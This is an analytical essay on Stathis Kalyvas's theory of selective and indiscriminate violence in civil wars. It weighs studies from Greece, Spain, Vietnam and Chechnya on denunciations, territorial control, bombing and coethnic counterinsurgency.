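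Such quarrels could begin long before a war. In 1942, during the Japanese occupation of the Philippines, assassins killed eight prominent men in Iloilo. The historian Alfred McCoy traced all eight killings to prewar election contests between local factions. In most cases, the leaders of the opposing factions had been personal rivals for a decade or more and usually lived on the same town square.

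Powerful armies are also easy to mislead if they depend on local informants. After the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, local factions accused one another of being Taliban or al-Qaeda so that the US Air Force would bomb their rivals. In Kosovo, an Albanian woman told American soldiers that a Serb had kidnapped her during the war. They arrested him, then learned that her family had been trying to force him to sell them his flat. The Americans concluded that she had accused him falsely to get the flat, although they had no proof.

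Denunciations happen even in close-knit communities, where people have reasons to trust each other. In his own summary of *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, Kalyvas argues that this is partly because most people are averse to violence. Someone who could never shoot a neighbour may be willing to secretly give his name to a person with a gun. Close contact also gives people the grudges and the information they need to make a damaging accusation.

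### How wrong can an armed group be?

False accusations are a problem for the armed group too. If it kills loyal people because a neighbour who wanted their land accused them, loyalty offers less protection.

We can add this to the formula for defection. Let *p* be the chance that the group kills someone who defects, and *e* the chance that it kills someone who stays loyal. As before, *u* is the cost of dying and *i* is the gain from defecting safely. Staying loyal is now the better choice when

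(*p* − *e*)*u* > (1 − *p*)*i*

Suppose *u* is 100, *i* is 20 and *p* is 25%. The right side is then 15. The left side is 25 if the group never kills loyal people and 20 if it kills 5% of them, so the villager stays loyal in both cases. At 10% the two sides are equal, and above that the villager does better by defecting. If the group kills at random, *e* equals *p*, so the left side is zero and the killing deters nobody, which is the simplest form of Kalyvas's objection to indiscriminate violence.

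A group can therefore make some mistakes and still frighten people into obedience. It can make many more if nobody recognises them as mistakes, because villagers act on what they believe about *p* and *e*. This is probably why the IRA's campaign against informers worked even though Peter Hart found that few of the people it killed had informed. Neighbours who believed the victims were informers overestimated the danger of informing and underestimated the danger of staying loyal.

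This kind of ignorance has limits. If the whole village knows that a dead man had been feuding with the local committee's chairman over a field, people may suspect that he was killed because of it. It would also have been hard to persuade anyone in Gerbesi that the young children had been informers.

### Private and political motives together

Kalyvas rejects two common explanations of how so many killings with private origins belong to the war. One, which he associates with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, is that civil war removes authority and lets people pursue any grudge or profit they like. The other, which he associates with the political theorist Carl Schmitt, is that people kill as members of opposing groups, so a neighbour becomes an enemy only because he is on the other side.

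Kalyvas argues that private and political motives depend on each other. National leaders have weapons and money but don't know the villages. Villagers have local knowledge and local enemies, but usually lack the means to kill with impunity. Each group supplies what the other lacks, and he calls the resulting violence, which serves both, "joint production". A killing can therefore be part of both a war between Communists and the government and a feud over an inheritance, with no single true motive.

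The strongest evidence that feuds alone aren't enough to cause killings comes from San Pedro, a small town in Guatemala. Its people had competed over religion and local politics for decades before 1980 without killing each other over it. Then the army recruited agents and spies in the town, and some of them used their new power for revenge, money and sex. Benjamin Paul and William Demarest, who studied the town, concluded that the army's recruitment had turned old quarrels into murders.

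Outsiders often miss the private side of a war because people describe their quarrels in whatever political language will get them help. A family feud enters the record as a fight between left and right, and researchers who work from national statistics then count it as political violence.

Kalyvas presents examples from dozens of wars, which suggest that the pattern is not unique to Greece. But he concedes that the evidence is anecdotal, and that nobody yet knows how much local quarrels matter compared with the issues that divide a country. The examples also come from people explaining killings afterwards, sometimes many years later. A victim's family may prefer to blame a jealous neighbour, who may prefer to blame politics.

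### Doubts about the Greek evidence

The Argolid study has a similar weakness. Kalyvas tests the theory carefully in one region, then relies on anecdotes to suggest that the same thing happens elsewhere. In his 2012 review, he described the Greek test as having a "limited setting". Clayton and colleagues think that anecdotes were probably the only option for a book built around a single case, but that they obviously don't prove the theory holds elsewhere.

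They are more worried about how he measured control. The authorities who wrote most of the military and court records were a party to the war. They knew relatively little about guerrillas who were trying to stay hidden, and people had good reasons to lie to officials. The interviews help correct this, but they took place long after the war. If villagers' memories and the written records share a bias, agreement between them could make a false story look well supported.

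Kalyvas, who had developed the theory, rated the villages himself while he was researching the killings. Where the evidence on control was ambiguous, knowing that people had died in a village could have nudged him towards the rating his theory predicted. There is no sign that he did this deliberately, but an unintentional bias could still have affected the results. Ratings by someone who didn't know where the killings had happened would have been more convincing.

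Even if the ratings were perfect, endogeneity would still be a problem. Villages were not randomly assigned to one side, so residents' views may have affected both who controlled a village and who died there. Clayton and colleagues cite the four interviewees who moved from left to right as a hint that control creates allegiance. But four people are weak evidence, and because the left lost the war, they had many reasons to change sides or to say they had.

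Clayton and colleagues also question how widely the theory applies. It assumes that armed groups use violence to deter defection and that fighters follow orders, which is less plausible for groups whose members join mainly to loot. It is also a theory of irregular war, and a war with front lines can look very different, as Spain's did in the 1930s.

### Spain behind the lines

In the Spanish Civil War of 1936 to 1939, each side firmly controlled its own territory, except close to the front. According to Kalyvas's model, a group with such firm control has little reason to kill civilians. Yet by one estimate, Franco's Nationalists deliberately killed roughly 84,000 civilians, and the left killed roughly 38,000.

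In *Rivalry and Revenge*, Balcells tried to explain why these deaths were common in some places and rare in others. Her data cover all 1,062 municipalities in Catalonia, which the Republicans held for most of the war. She looked at executions and other face-to-face killings and left out bombing, because killers on the ground needed local help. When left-wing militias arrived in a town, they asked the local antifascist committee about right-wing residents. The committee could hand over a list or even make the arrests itself. It could also refuse to help, or warn people in time for them to escape.

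Balcells expected committees to be most willing to help where left and right had been evenly matched before the war, because killing some opponents there could decide who ran the town afterwards. Where one side was far ahead, its supporters had nothing to gain from killing, and the weaker side's supporters couldn't have changed the balance without killing an enormous number of people.

She measured how close the February 1936 election had been in each municipality with the index

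1 − ((*L* − *R*)/100)²

where *L* and *R* are the left's and right's percentages of the vote. A town that voted entirely for one side scores 0, a 70–30 split scores 0.84 and an even split scores 1. In places where the left killed anyone, going from a 70–30 split to an even one went with roughly 25% more killings. The index didn't predict whether there would be any killings at all. One reason is that in many places the only victim was the priest, whom revolutionaries often felt obliged to kill whatever the local politics.

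This result is compatible with Kalyvas's claim that evenly contested villages are relatively peaceful. He means places where two armed groups are equally strong, while Balcells means places where voters had been evenly divided but one armed group now had full control. If both are right, a politically divided village might be fairly safe while neither army could protect informers, then become much more dangerous once one of them took over.

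When the Nationalists conquered Catalonia, mostly in early 1939, they carried out executions too. A close election still predicted more killings, but the effect was smaller, about 17% for a similar change in the index. Earlier killings by the left were now a better predictor. Among municipalities with very close elections, the Nationalists executed an average of 6.6 people where the left had killed at least four, and 0.5 where it had killed one or none. Some of this gap must be due to population, since bigger towns tend to have more victims of both sides. But the link remained when Balcells adjusted for population, and local histories describe people denouncing neighbours in revenge for the earlier killings. She found consistent results in several other Spanish provinces.

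Kalyvas accepts that conventional wars follow a different logic, and notes that Balcells still explains killing through dealings between armed groups and local people. Her findings challenge his idea that full control makes killing unnecessary more than his claim that control produces collaboration, which she assumes is right. She argues that people under full military control have no incentive to act against the group that rules them, so their wartime behaviour doesn't reveal which side they would prefer to win. Armed groups looking for hidden enemies therefore relied on people's prewar politics.

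## Vietnam: rated hamlets, selective killing and bombing

Kalyvas rated the villages of the Argolid himself while he was finding out who had died in them. For South Vietnam, he could use ratings that American officers had made in the late 1960s, long before he developed his theory. These ratings covered more than 11,000 hamlets, the clusters of houses that make up a Vietnamese village, so they also allow a much larger test than one Greek region does.

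### How the US military rated hamlets

The ratings come from the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES). In October 1966 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, asked the CIA for a computerised way to measure progress in the countryside. A team of three designed the first version in two weeks, according to Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population*. Every month, American military advisers toured the hamlets in their districts with Vietnamese officials and graded each one from A (best) to E (worst) on 18 criteria, from Vietcong attacks to schools and farming programmes.

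This version relied heavily on the advisers' impressions, and two studies in 1968 found that the grades didn't always match conditions in the hamlets. The military then hired a consulting firm to write a more objective version, which *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin 2017) describes in detail. From July 1969 the advisers and their staff answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy, and a computer calculated the grade. Some questions were quite indirect, such as whether any households had motor vehicles and whether farmland lay uncultivated because of poor security (*Data Appendix*).

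The computer scored 19 groups of questions separately. For each group, it started with the five grades equally likely, then updated the odds with each answer. Suppose, using made-up percentages, that "no attacks this month" is the right answer for 90% of A hamlets, 70% of B hamlets, 50% of C hamlets, 30% of D hamlets and 10% of E hamlets. After that answer, the chance that the hamlet is an A is 0.9/2.5, or 36%, and the chances for B, C, D and E are 28%, 20%, 12% and 4%. If grades are worth from 5 points for an A down to 1 for an E, the hamlet's expected score is 3.8. The computer would round this to 4, a B. It then combined the 19 rounded scores into one overall grade.

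The actual percentages were less scientific than the arithmetic makes them look. For one group of questions, the designers asked field officers to estimate the percentages, got very different answers, threw out the most extreme ones and averaged the rest.

The answers could also be wrong. Belcher notes that most advisers depended on local officials and translators because they spoke little Vietnamese, and that the advisers' superiors wanted to see improvement. David Donovan, who watched officers collect the data, wrote in a memoir that overworked advisers rushed the job, left it to subordinates and raised the grades over time to suggest progress. Dell and Querubin accept that haste was probably common but point out that the scores tended to get worse over the period they studied, which steady inflation would not produce.

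If every adviser exaggerated by the same amount, we could still compare hamlets with each other. Uneven errors are more worrying. An adviser who heard that the Vietcong had killed someone in a hamlet might have rated it less secure for that reason. Kalyvas's own ratings in Greece have a similar problem, although the advisers, unlike him, had no stake in his theory.

### Where each side killed

*The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (Kalyvas and Kocher 2009) uses the HES to compare violence against civilians with the level of control in each hamlet. The Vietcong killed selectively mainly in zone 4, where they were dominant but did not have full control. American and South Vietnamese forces used indiscriminate violence mainly in the hamlets that the Vietcong controlled most firmly. The most contested hamlets had less violence of either kind.

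All three findings fit Kalyvas's predictions, including the surprising one about parity. They also fit his original model better than the simplified version by Kikuta and colleagues, in which killing can peak at parity if a group doesn't mind killing the wrong person. However, we can't tell from these findings why contested hamlets were quiet. Neighbours may have been too frightened to denounce each other, as Kalyvas thinks, or the armed groups may have had an understanding like the one in Binh Nghia.

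Violent incidents in South Vietnam occurred mainly in hamlets that one side already dominated, so anyone who used them to find contested areas would have looked in the wrong places. A hamlet without any killings could have been firmly under government control, firmly under Vietcong control or evenly split.

Bombing was especially closely correlated with territorial control. In Kalyvas and Kocher's data, American aircraft bombed fully Vietcong-controlled hamlets about ten times as often as fully government-controlled ones, and about four times as often as the most contested ones. This fits Kalyvas's expectation that incumbents use indiscriminate violence where their rivals have full control, but it doesn't show whether the bombing helped the government.

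### Why bombing might help the enemy

McGeorge Bundy, the US national security adviser, told President Johnson that a policy of reprisals would deter guerrilla warfare by making its consequences more severe. Aircraft dropped leaflets to warn villagers. One showed a ruined village with the text "if you support the Viet Cong, your village will look like this."

A villager who obeyed could still be bombed. Half the bombs from an F-105, a common American bomber, landed more than 447 feet from the target, which was accurate enough to hit a village but not the guerrillas in it. Another leaflet, which Dell and Querubin reproduce, told people not to attend Vietcong meetings and to ask the Vietcong to leave. The rice farmer in Hiep Hoa who sat through a midnight rally could hardly have done either safely. Even if he had, bombs could still have hit his house because of what his neighbours did.

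Kalyvas expects indiscriminate violence to backfire. It can even make joining the insurgents safer than remaining a civilian, because insurgents may be harder to find and kill.

The formula for loyalty from the Greek case shows how. With *p* as the risk of dying for villagers who help the Vietcong and *e* as the risk for those who refuse, refusing is the better choice when

(*p* − *e*)*u* > (1 − *p*)*i*

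Suppose bombing gives everyone in the village a 10% chance of dying, but the Vietcong can reduce this to 6% for their helpers by sharing their tunnels and air-raid warnings. If the loss from dying, *u*, is 100, the left side is −4. Anyone who gains anything from helping the Vietcong will now do so, and so will people who mildly dislike them.

As Kalyvas recognises, this works only if the rival can offer protection. Suppose the Vietcong have no tunnels and the army also hunts their helpers, who therefore have a 15% chance of dying. The left side is then +5. For a villager who gains *i* = 5 from helping the Vietcong, the right side is 4.25, so the villager refuses, however much they hate the people dropping the bombs. Indiscriminate violence can therefore succeed against insurgents who are too weak to shelter anyone.

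Bombing may also work by turning a whole community against the insurgents. Jason Lyall, a political scientist, found that Russian shelling in Chechnya reduced later insurgent attacks. He suggests that villagers learn from shelling that the insurgents can't protect them and that having insurgents nearby puts them in danger. The villagers may then push the insurgents out or change sides together, which one family can't do alone. The Vietcong were probably much harder for a village to pressure than the small, local groups in Chechnya, because the Vietcong had a strict party hierarchy and could call on fighters from elsewhere.

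### What happened to the bombed hamlets

Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, tested whether bombing changed who controlled a hamlet. For each of 10,075 hamlets, they took the HES rating of nearby Vietcong military activity in July 1969, checked whether American aircraft had struck within two kilometres in September, and took the rating again in December. The table shows results calculated from their counts.

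| Rating in July | Hamlets | Bombed in September | Moved towards the government by December (unbombed / bombed) | Moved towards the Vietcong by December (unbombed / bombed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full government control | 1,103 | 1% | – | 31% / 60% |
| Moderate government control | 2,865 | 5% | 12% / 1% | 25% / 36% |
| Contested | 3,161 | 8% | 29% / 23% | 17% / 21% |
| Moderate Vietcong control | 2,237 | 10% | 50% / 39% | 3% / 4% |
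| Full Vietcong control | 709 | 41% | 49% / 26% | – |

The government did worse in bombed hamlets than in unbombed ones in every row. The gap among contested hamlets is small enough to be due to chance, and the first row includes only ten bombed hamlets. But the difference is large in the last row, where about half of the unbombed hamlets under full Vietcong control moved towards the government within five months, compared with about a quarter of the bombed ones.

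Bombing may not explain this result, because pilots may have bombed the hamlets where the Vietcong were strongest, which would have been hard to win back anyway. Kocher and colleagues therefore adjusted for Vietcong strength in the surrounding district, and separately compared 1,273 hamlets with similar population, terrain, wealth and earlier control. In the matched comparison, bombing made a fully Vietcong-controlled hamlet about 13 percentage points more likely to stay that way.

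They also tried to isolate the effect by using the July and August ratings to predict which hamlets would be bombed in September, while holding the September rating constant. This works only if the earlier ratings have no other connection with control in December, which Dell and Querubin doubt. The method could fail if, for example, the Vietcong had run a hamlet all summer and the army swept through it in September. The September rating would look good, but the Vietcong's local network might still be there and could bring them back by December, with or without bombing.

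Kocher and colleagues also had no data on ground operations. If troops fought differently around bombed hamlets, some of the apparent effect of bombing could be due to the troops. The study is decent evidence that bombing helped the Vietcong, but the evidence would be stronger if hamlets had been bombed nearly at random.

### An experiment in rounding

Dell and Querubin found that planners used a hamlet's overall HES grade as one factor in deciding where to send air strikes, and that the grade depended on rounding.

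If the grade combined only two scores, a hamlet with 4.70 and 4.50 would get two 5s after rounding, and so an A. A hamlet with 4.70 and 4.49 would get a 5 and a 4, which the computer would average to 4.5 and round down to a B. The two hamlets are practically identical, but the planners saw only the letters, and a worse letter made an air strike more likely.

The real system worked the same way, but with 19 scores instead of two. The computer never printed the unrounded scores, so Dell and Querubin had to reconstruct them. They got the advisers' answers from old data tapes and found the tables of percentages in uncatalogued documents at an army base in Washington. They could then measure how far each hamlet's score was from the nearest threshold, and compare hamlets that had just missed a better grade with those that had just received one.

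Hamlets just below and just above the thresholds had similar histories, including similar numbers of Vietcong attacks as far back as 1964. But in the quarter after the computer assigned the grades, the share of months in which bombs or shells hit near people's homes was 5.4 percentage points higher in the hamlets just below. The share averaged 28% across the whole sample. Over the rest of the American war, the difference averaged 4.4 points.

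Several checks suggest that the grades caused this difference. During a trial run in 1969, the computer calculated grades but nobody sent them to the planners, and hamlets just below the thresholds got no extra bombing. Advisers couldn't have deliberately moved a hamlet over a threshold, because the percentages were secret and the calculation needed a mainframe. Dell and Querubin also found no immediate difference in ground operations, naval attacks, local militias or aid teams, which addresses the main gap in the earlier study.

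Any later difference between the two groups should therefore be an effect of the extra bombing. Hamlets just below the thresholds were roughly 4.5 points more likely to be in a village with a Vietcong guerrilla squad. Dell and Querubin scale this up to estimate the effect of a typical amount of bombing. Bombs or shells hit the average hamlet in 26% of months, which is about six times the 4.4-point difference at the threshold, so the estimated effect is also about six times as large. They get these results for average bombing compared with none:

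| Outcome | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Village has a Vietcong guerrilla squad | +27 |
| Vietcong political organisation is active | +25 |
| Armed Vietcong are present in the hamlet | +15 |
| Vietcong attack local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes | −25 |
| Children have access to a primary school | −16 |
| Households take part in non-Communist organisations | −13 |

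These effects are large, given that on average only 38% of the hamlets had a guerrilla squad in their village. The squads consisted of part-time fighters from the village itself, so the increase can't simply be Vietcong troops moving in from elsewhere. Bombing one village also had little effect on its neighbours, and what effect it had mostly helped the Vietcong there too.

The direction of the effects is much more certain than their size. Allowing for the margin of error, the estimate for guerrilla squads ranges from about 5 to 49 points, and the scaling assumes that each additional month of bombing has the same effect as the last. The results also apply to hamlets that planners bombed because of a letter grade. Planners with good intelligence about a Vietcong base would have bombed it whatever the hamlet's grade, and those strikes might have been more useful.

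The most relevant question for Kalyvas's theory is whether ordinary people changed whom they helped. The share of households taking part in the Vietcong's political organisation rose by an estimated 4 percentage points, from an average of only 3%, but this estimate is too imprecise to rely on. Paying taxes is also a form of collaboration, so the fall in tax collection suggests that people collaborated less with the government, though some of the fall could be due to tax collectors no longer daring to visit.

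The bombing also failed to move many people into government territory, which some of its supporters saw as its purpose. Under what the political scientist Samuel Huntington called "forced-draft urbanization," bombing would empty the countryside, and the government could control the peasants once they were in the cities. Experience in the refugee camps suggests he was right that people would cooperate once they got there, but Dell and Querubin found that few people moved. One peasant who fled to Saigon said that most of those still in his village were poor farmers, and that some had left but come back because they couldn't make a living elsewhere.

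We still can't tell why bombing helped the Vietcong. Kalyvas would say that people who could not get safety by cooperating with the government looked for it on the other side. The hearts-and-minds explanation would be that bombing made people angry. One North Vietnamese soldier, whose fiancée died in an American air strike on Haiphong, was clearly not looking for safety when he went south. He "desperately wanted to go and kill a couple of Americans." In interviews with Vietcong prisoners and defectors, volunteers also reported grievances against the government more often than draftees did. Both explanations predict more guerrillas in bombed villages, and both may be right.

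### Raiding villages or living in them

Dell and Querubin's second comparison, between areas under US Marine and US Army command, seems to be a direct test of hearts and minds. The Marines commanded the northernmost military region of South Vietnam, and the Army commanded the one just south of it. The Army relied on heavy firepower and on raids to find and destroy the enemy. William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, summed up his approach as "firepower". The Marines put small units into villages to work with local security forces, avoided heavy weapons there, and built schools, roads and markets.

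Hamlets just north of the boundary fared differently from hamlets just south of it, as would be expected if the difference in strategy mattered. On the Marine side, the Vietcong attacked less and were less likely to be present, and the hamlets had more of the public services that the Marines had focused on. In surveys, people there also expressed better opinions of the United States and of every level of the South Vietnamese government. Before the Americans arrived in force, the two sides had been fairly similar, including in their levels of Vietcong attacks.

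Dell and Querubin can't rule out other differences between the two services. They also don't claim that the Marines' approach was better than staying out of the war, since they could only compare it with the Army's.

The bigger problem for our purposes is that the Marines did two things at once. They helped villagers, and they also lived among them. A unit that sleeps in the village can protect informers and keep the Vietcong out at night, which is what Kalyvas means by control. Soldiers who arrive by helicopter and leave by dusk can't do that, however many guerrillas they kill. The result is therefore good news for both theories and doesn't help much in choosing between them. (The survey answers have the usual problem as well, because people with Marines living next door had a reason to sound friendly.)

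### Getting names from places the army doesn't hold

The South Vietnamese government got the names of a great many suspected Vietcong collaborators, although Kalyvas expects incumbents to bomb Vietcong territory because they can't get names there. In 1968 the government set up the Phoenix Program, with American advisers, to pool information about the civilians who worked for the Vietcong. In *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence*, Douglass (2015) analysed the programme's database, which covers 73,712 suspects between 1970 and 1972.

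Douglass found that about 50,000 of the Phoenix suspects had been killed, captured or persuaded to defect. Of these, 31% were killed, 45% were arrested or captured, and 24% turned themselves in, although critics have often described Phoenix as an assassination programme. Officials had entered about two-thirds of all the records only after the suspect was dead, was in custody or had changed sides, and the remaining third were closer to a list of targets.

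The defection of To Van Xiem shows how a government can learn about people it has no access to. He had come from North Vietnam in 1966 to work on the Vietcong's farmers' association in the south. In March 1971 he gave himself up, citing hardship, short rations and the government's almost total control of the province. He wasn't on any blacklist, and the security forces had never heard of him. His interrogators produced a 30-page report with details of 52 other people.

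Xiem gave up partly because the government controlled the province, which fits Kalyvas's claim that control produces collaboration. But his information could have led to people anywhere he had worked, without anyone there having to risk denouncing a neighbour. The paramilitaries in Barrancabermeja also got most of their names this way.

Another study by Douglass, which Kalyvas discusses in his 2012 review, makes this problem for the model more general. Douglass found that the government's selective violence fell disproportionately on contested areas and areas partly controlled by the Vietcong. Under the model, civilians there should have been too afraid of retaliation to talk. Yet the government got information from them, and communities that provided more of it suffered more selective and less indiscriminate violence.

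Douglass suggests that the threat of indiscriminate violence made people talk. This can be reconciled with the bombing studies, which seem to have found the opposite. Villagers have a reason to comply if they can avoid shelling by giving up a few names. They could not avoid the bombing around the HES thresholds this way, because it depended on whether a computer had rounded a score up or down. But the causation could also run the other way, since an army that already has names from a village can arrest people there and has less reason to shell it.

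Bhavnani, Miodownik and Choi's study of the West Bank and Gaza found a similar pattern. Israel used selective violence in places that Palestinian factions largely controlled, and was less likely to do so where its own control was incomplete, which is roughly where Kalyvas's model would put most of an incumbent's selective killing. Even areas of mixed control had a moderate amount of selective violence, mostly by Israel.

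Kalyvas accepts that a government with overwhelming resources can interrogate civilians and defectors or threaten a whole community, so it doesn't have to wait for a villager to come forward. He also suggests that long wars make this easier, because each time a place changes hands, the side that leaves keeps what it has learned about its residents.

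## Chechnya and Afghanistan: shelling, shared ethnicity and blame

American bombing seems to have strengthened the Vietcong. But in Chechnya, a small, mostly Muslim republic in southern Russia, insurgents attacked less after Russian artillery shelled a village.

Russian troops re-entered Chechnya in October 1999, after two insurgent commanders based there had invaded the neighbouring republic of Dagestan. By the following spring the insurgents had given up open battle, and 70 to 80 bands of 10 to 25 fighters were laying mines and ambushing patrols. Nearly 80,000 Russian soldiers were fighting them in an area the size of New Jersey.

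### Why the shelling was close to random

After German troops razed the Russian village of Liakhovo during the Second World War, the number of partisan bands in the surrounding region rose from 39 to 74 because existing bands had split up. German violence had made it too dangerous to gather in large groups. An increase like this is easy to mistake for a backlash against an attack on civilians.

*Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) compares villages that Russian artillery hit with similar villages that it didn't, to avoid this kind of mistake. It covers 159 strikes between June 2000 and December 2005 from two bases, Shali and Khankala, which had 147 towns and villages within range. The strikes hit 73 of these at least once and killed at least 265 people.

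Most of the fire (71%) came from Shali, where gunners practised "harassment and interdiction". They fired at random intervals on random days, without evidence that insurgents were nearby, so that nobody could move around safely. Lyall attributes the rest, from Khankala, mainly to drunkenness and accidents. One village leader said of the gunners, "As a rule, they fire every time they get drunk," and Russian prosecutors charged some soldiers with firing artillery while drunk.

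The villages the Russians shelled mostly resembled the ones they missed, as they should if the fire was random. Population, poverty and terrain barely helped predict which villages they would shell. Altitude was the best predictor, and it was only slightly better than chance. Strikes were also spread fairly evenly across the week, with between 19 and 24 on each day.

The officers might still have aimed at places they knew were troublesome. Lyall therefore paired the village hit in each strike with a similar village that was not shelled in the same period. He matched the villages on eight characteristics, including size, poverty and whether there was a Russian garrison, and on the number of insurgent attacks and Russian raids over the previous 90 days. For example, he paired Sharo-Argun, a poor village of 540 people that the Russians shelled on 5 June 2005, with Guni, a poor village of 710.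 Neither had a garrison or had seen an attack or a raid in the previous 90 days.

He then compared the average number of insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike, and did the same for nearby villages:

| Villages | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Matched but not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |
| Neighbours of shelled villages | 1.55 | 1.43 | −0.12 |
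| Neighbours of matched villages | 1.72 | 1.62 | −0.10 |

Attacks fell slightly even where there was no shelling, so the estimated effect is the difference between the first two changes. This is a reduction of 0.51 attacks per strike, or 24% of the earlier level, and about 81 fewer attacks over all 159 strikes, with a margin of error from 28 to 136. The insurgents don't seem to have moved their attacks nearby, since attacks changed by almost the same amount in both groups of neighbours. Attacks also fell more after strikes that killed or wounded people, which is the opposite of what we would expect if anger were driving them.

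Ninety days may be too short a period, because people can hold a grievance for years. Lyall doubts that this explains his result, because insurgents were most likely to make their first attack within two weeks of a strike, and the likelihood then fell steadily. But ethnographic evidence from Chechen villages suggests that random violence led to more insurgent activity in the same places after a delay of at least six months. If that is right, Lyall measured a real lull, but the shelling may have reduced attacks for only a few months.

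### Fewer attacks, but more collaboration?

We can't tell from a fall in attacks whom the villagers were helping. They may have started informing on the insurgents, or they may have begged the insurgents to fight somewhere else while telling the Russians nothing. Or the shelling may have kept fighters off the roads, as the Russians intended, without changing what any villager did.

Even if Lyall is right that shelling turns villagers against the insurgents, villagers may respond in different ways. In other wars, they have petitioned guerrillas to stop, formed militias to keep them out or gone over to the government together. Only the last two would count as collaboration with the Russians. Lyall concedes that a full test would need detailed records of who joined, helped or left the insurgents. Such records don't exist for Chechnya, so his study is only weak evidence about collaboration, though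 it is good evidence about violence.

Lyall's finding still needs reconciling with those from Vietnam. Differences in what the researchers measured don't fully explain the conflict, since Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased Vietcong attacks as well as Vietcong presence. Nor does the length of the studies, since bombed hamlets in Kocher and colleagues' data were already doing worse after about three months, which is as long as the period Lyall studied.

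The difference between the insurgents may matter more. A Chechen band of 20 men was easier for villagers to pressure than the Vietcong and could offer them little protection. Kalyvas considers such protection necessary for indiscriminate violence to backfire. By 2005, only 500 to 750 of the 10,000 to 12,000 fighters who had first resisted the Russians remained active.

Zhukov (2023), who also uses data from Chechnya, argues that repression works once it inflicts losses faster than the opposition can replace them. Civilians then conclude that backing the rebels is more dangerous than backing the government, even if the government is doing most of the harm. Below that threshold, repression provokes more resistance. This could explain Vietnam, where the insurgents could bring in replacements from the North.

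But the amount of shelling does not fit this theory well. The shelled places in Lyall's study had an average of about two recorded strikes each in five and a half years, while bombs or shells hit the average hamlet in Dell and Querubin's sample in about one month in four. If the quantity of violence was decisive in Chechnya, most of it must have come from something other than shelling, such as the raids on villages, many of which were carried out by other Chechens.

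### Fighting for the other side

Ethnic defection, or collaborating with an armed actor that opposes one's own ethnic group's cause, is more common than people think. Kalyvas (2008) examines it in *Ethnic Defection in Civil War*. In his account, the best predictors of it are which side controls the territory and how much violence the insurgents have already used. He argues that researchers have often confused groups with organisations by assuming that people in an ethnic war support whichever organisation claims to fight for their group.

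Insurgent violence leaves people who want revenge, and the insurgents' enemy can arm them. But Kalyvas thinks ethnic defection often begins with an organisation looking for collaborators, rather than with individuals spontaneously changing their minds. Someone who wants to defect needs somewhere to go, and turning defectors into a fighting force takes money and organisation.

Russia could supply both. Its main partner was Akhmad Kadyrov, a Muslim cleric who had supported the separatists in an earlier war in the 1990s. Moscow put him in charge of Chechnya in 2000. He was assassinated in 2004, and his son Ramzan later ruled the republic. Their militias, the *kadyrovtsy*, persuaded or forced insurgents to change sides and then used them to hunt their former comrades.

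In comments in Good Authority's *Ethnic Identity and Insurgent Violence* (2010), Lyall wrote that some 20,000 men had gone over to the Russian side out of disillusionment, greed and intimidation. This is more than his estimate of how many had fought the Russians at the start, so it probably includes later recruits and men who had done little fighting. Recruiting them was risky, since they might defect again, but *Defected and loyal?* describes the militias' methods of preventing this as effective.

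The Chechen case fits Kalyvas's argument fairly well. As Russia gained ground, it became safer to work for the Russians and more dangerous to refuse. But the defectors then helped Russia gain more ground, so collaboration was a cause of Russian control as well as a result of it.

### Russian and Chechen sweeps

Both Russian and Chechen forces carried out "sweeps", in which they sealed off a village, checked papers, searched houses and detained or killed suspected insurgents. Human Rights Watch's *Swept Under* (2002) describes Russian troops rounding up several thousand Chechens, mostly without legal process. Former detainees spoke of electric shocks and severe beatings, and witnesses said soldiers had executed at least eleven people. Human Rights Watch concluded that the sweeps had further reduced what little trust Chechen civilians still had in Russian troops.

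Lyall (2010), in *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?*, compared sweeps by all-Russian units with similar sweeps by pro-Russian Chechen units between 2000 and 2005. Both fought for the same government and used much the same tactic, so the main difference was the soldiers' ethnicity. Insurgent attacks fell by about 40% after Chechen sweeps relative to the Russian ones. After Russian sweeps, attacks rose by 7%, and the insurgents retaliated much sooner.

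Lyall's main explanation is that Chechen soldiers belonged to the same networks of families and acquaintances as the villagers. They could find out whose son had joined the insurgents, which Russian soldiers would struggle to do. They could also make threats that people believed, typically to kidnap and torture a suspect's relatives unless he gave up fighting.

We can put both advantages into the formulas from earlier sections. Refusing to help the insurgents is the better choice when

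(*p* − *e*)*u* > (1 − *p*)*i*

Local knowledge raises *p*, the chance that soldiers kill someone who is helping the insurgents, and lowers *e*, the chance that they kill someone who isn't. Suppose a villager loses 100 by dying and gains 20 by helping the insurgents and surviving. If a Russian unit has a *p* of 15% and an *e* of 12%, the added risk of death from helping is an expected loss of 3, and the expected gain is 17, so the villager helps. If a Chechen unit has a *p* of 30% and an *e* of 5%, the expected loss is 25 and the expected gain is 14, so the villager refuses.

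Threats to relatives raise *u*, the loss from getting caught. This can deter even the martyrs who, in Kalyvas's model, would still defect under full control. Someone who values the cause at 150 and their own life at 100, and has a 50% chance of being caught, expects to gain 75 and lose 50, so they go on fighting. If the soldiers would also torture their brother, and this raises *u* to 300, they expect to lose 150 and may well give up.

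On this account, shared ethnicity matters for the same reasons that control does. It gives soldiers information and makes their threats credible, whether or not civilians feel loyal to them. But Kalyvas measures control by how freely each side's forces can move, which leaves a gap. Russian troops could enter a village in force and still have little idea who in it was an insurgent.

Lyall calls the evidence for this explanation tentative. He rejects Chechen solidarity as an explanation for the difference, and doubts that the two kinds of unit simply used different tactics. However, some of the Chechen soldiers had been insurgents. They would have known names and hiding places whatever their ethnicity, as the Vietcong defector To Van Xiem did. Commanders also chose which unit to send where. If they sent Chechens to villages where the insurgents were already losing the will to fight, the Chechens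 would look more effective than they were, unless the comparison fully accounted for this.

The fall in attacks does not mean that Chechens accepted the militias. According to *Frankenstein in Grozny*, thousands of them are in a postponed blood feud with Kadyrov, his clan and the *kadyrovtsy*, which means they intend to take revenge when they can. Kalyvas thinks that people's preferences may come to match their behaviour if one side rules for long enough, but these Chechens' preferences have not changed after years of obedience.

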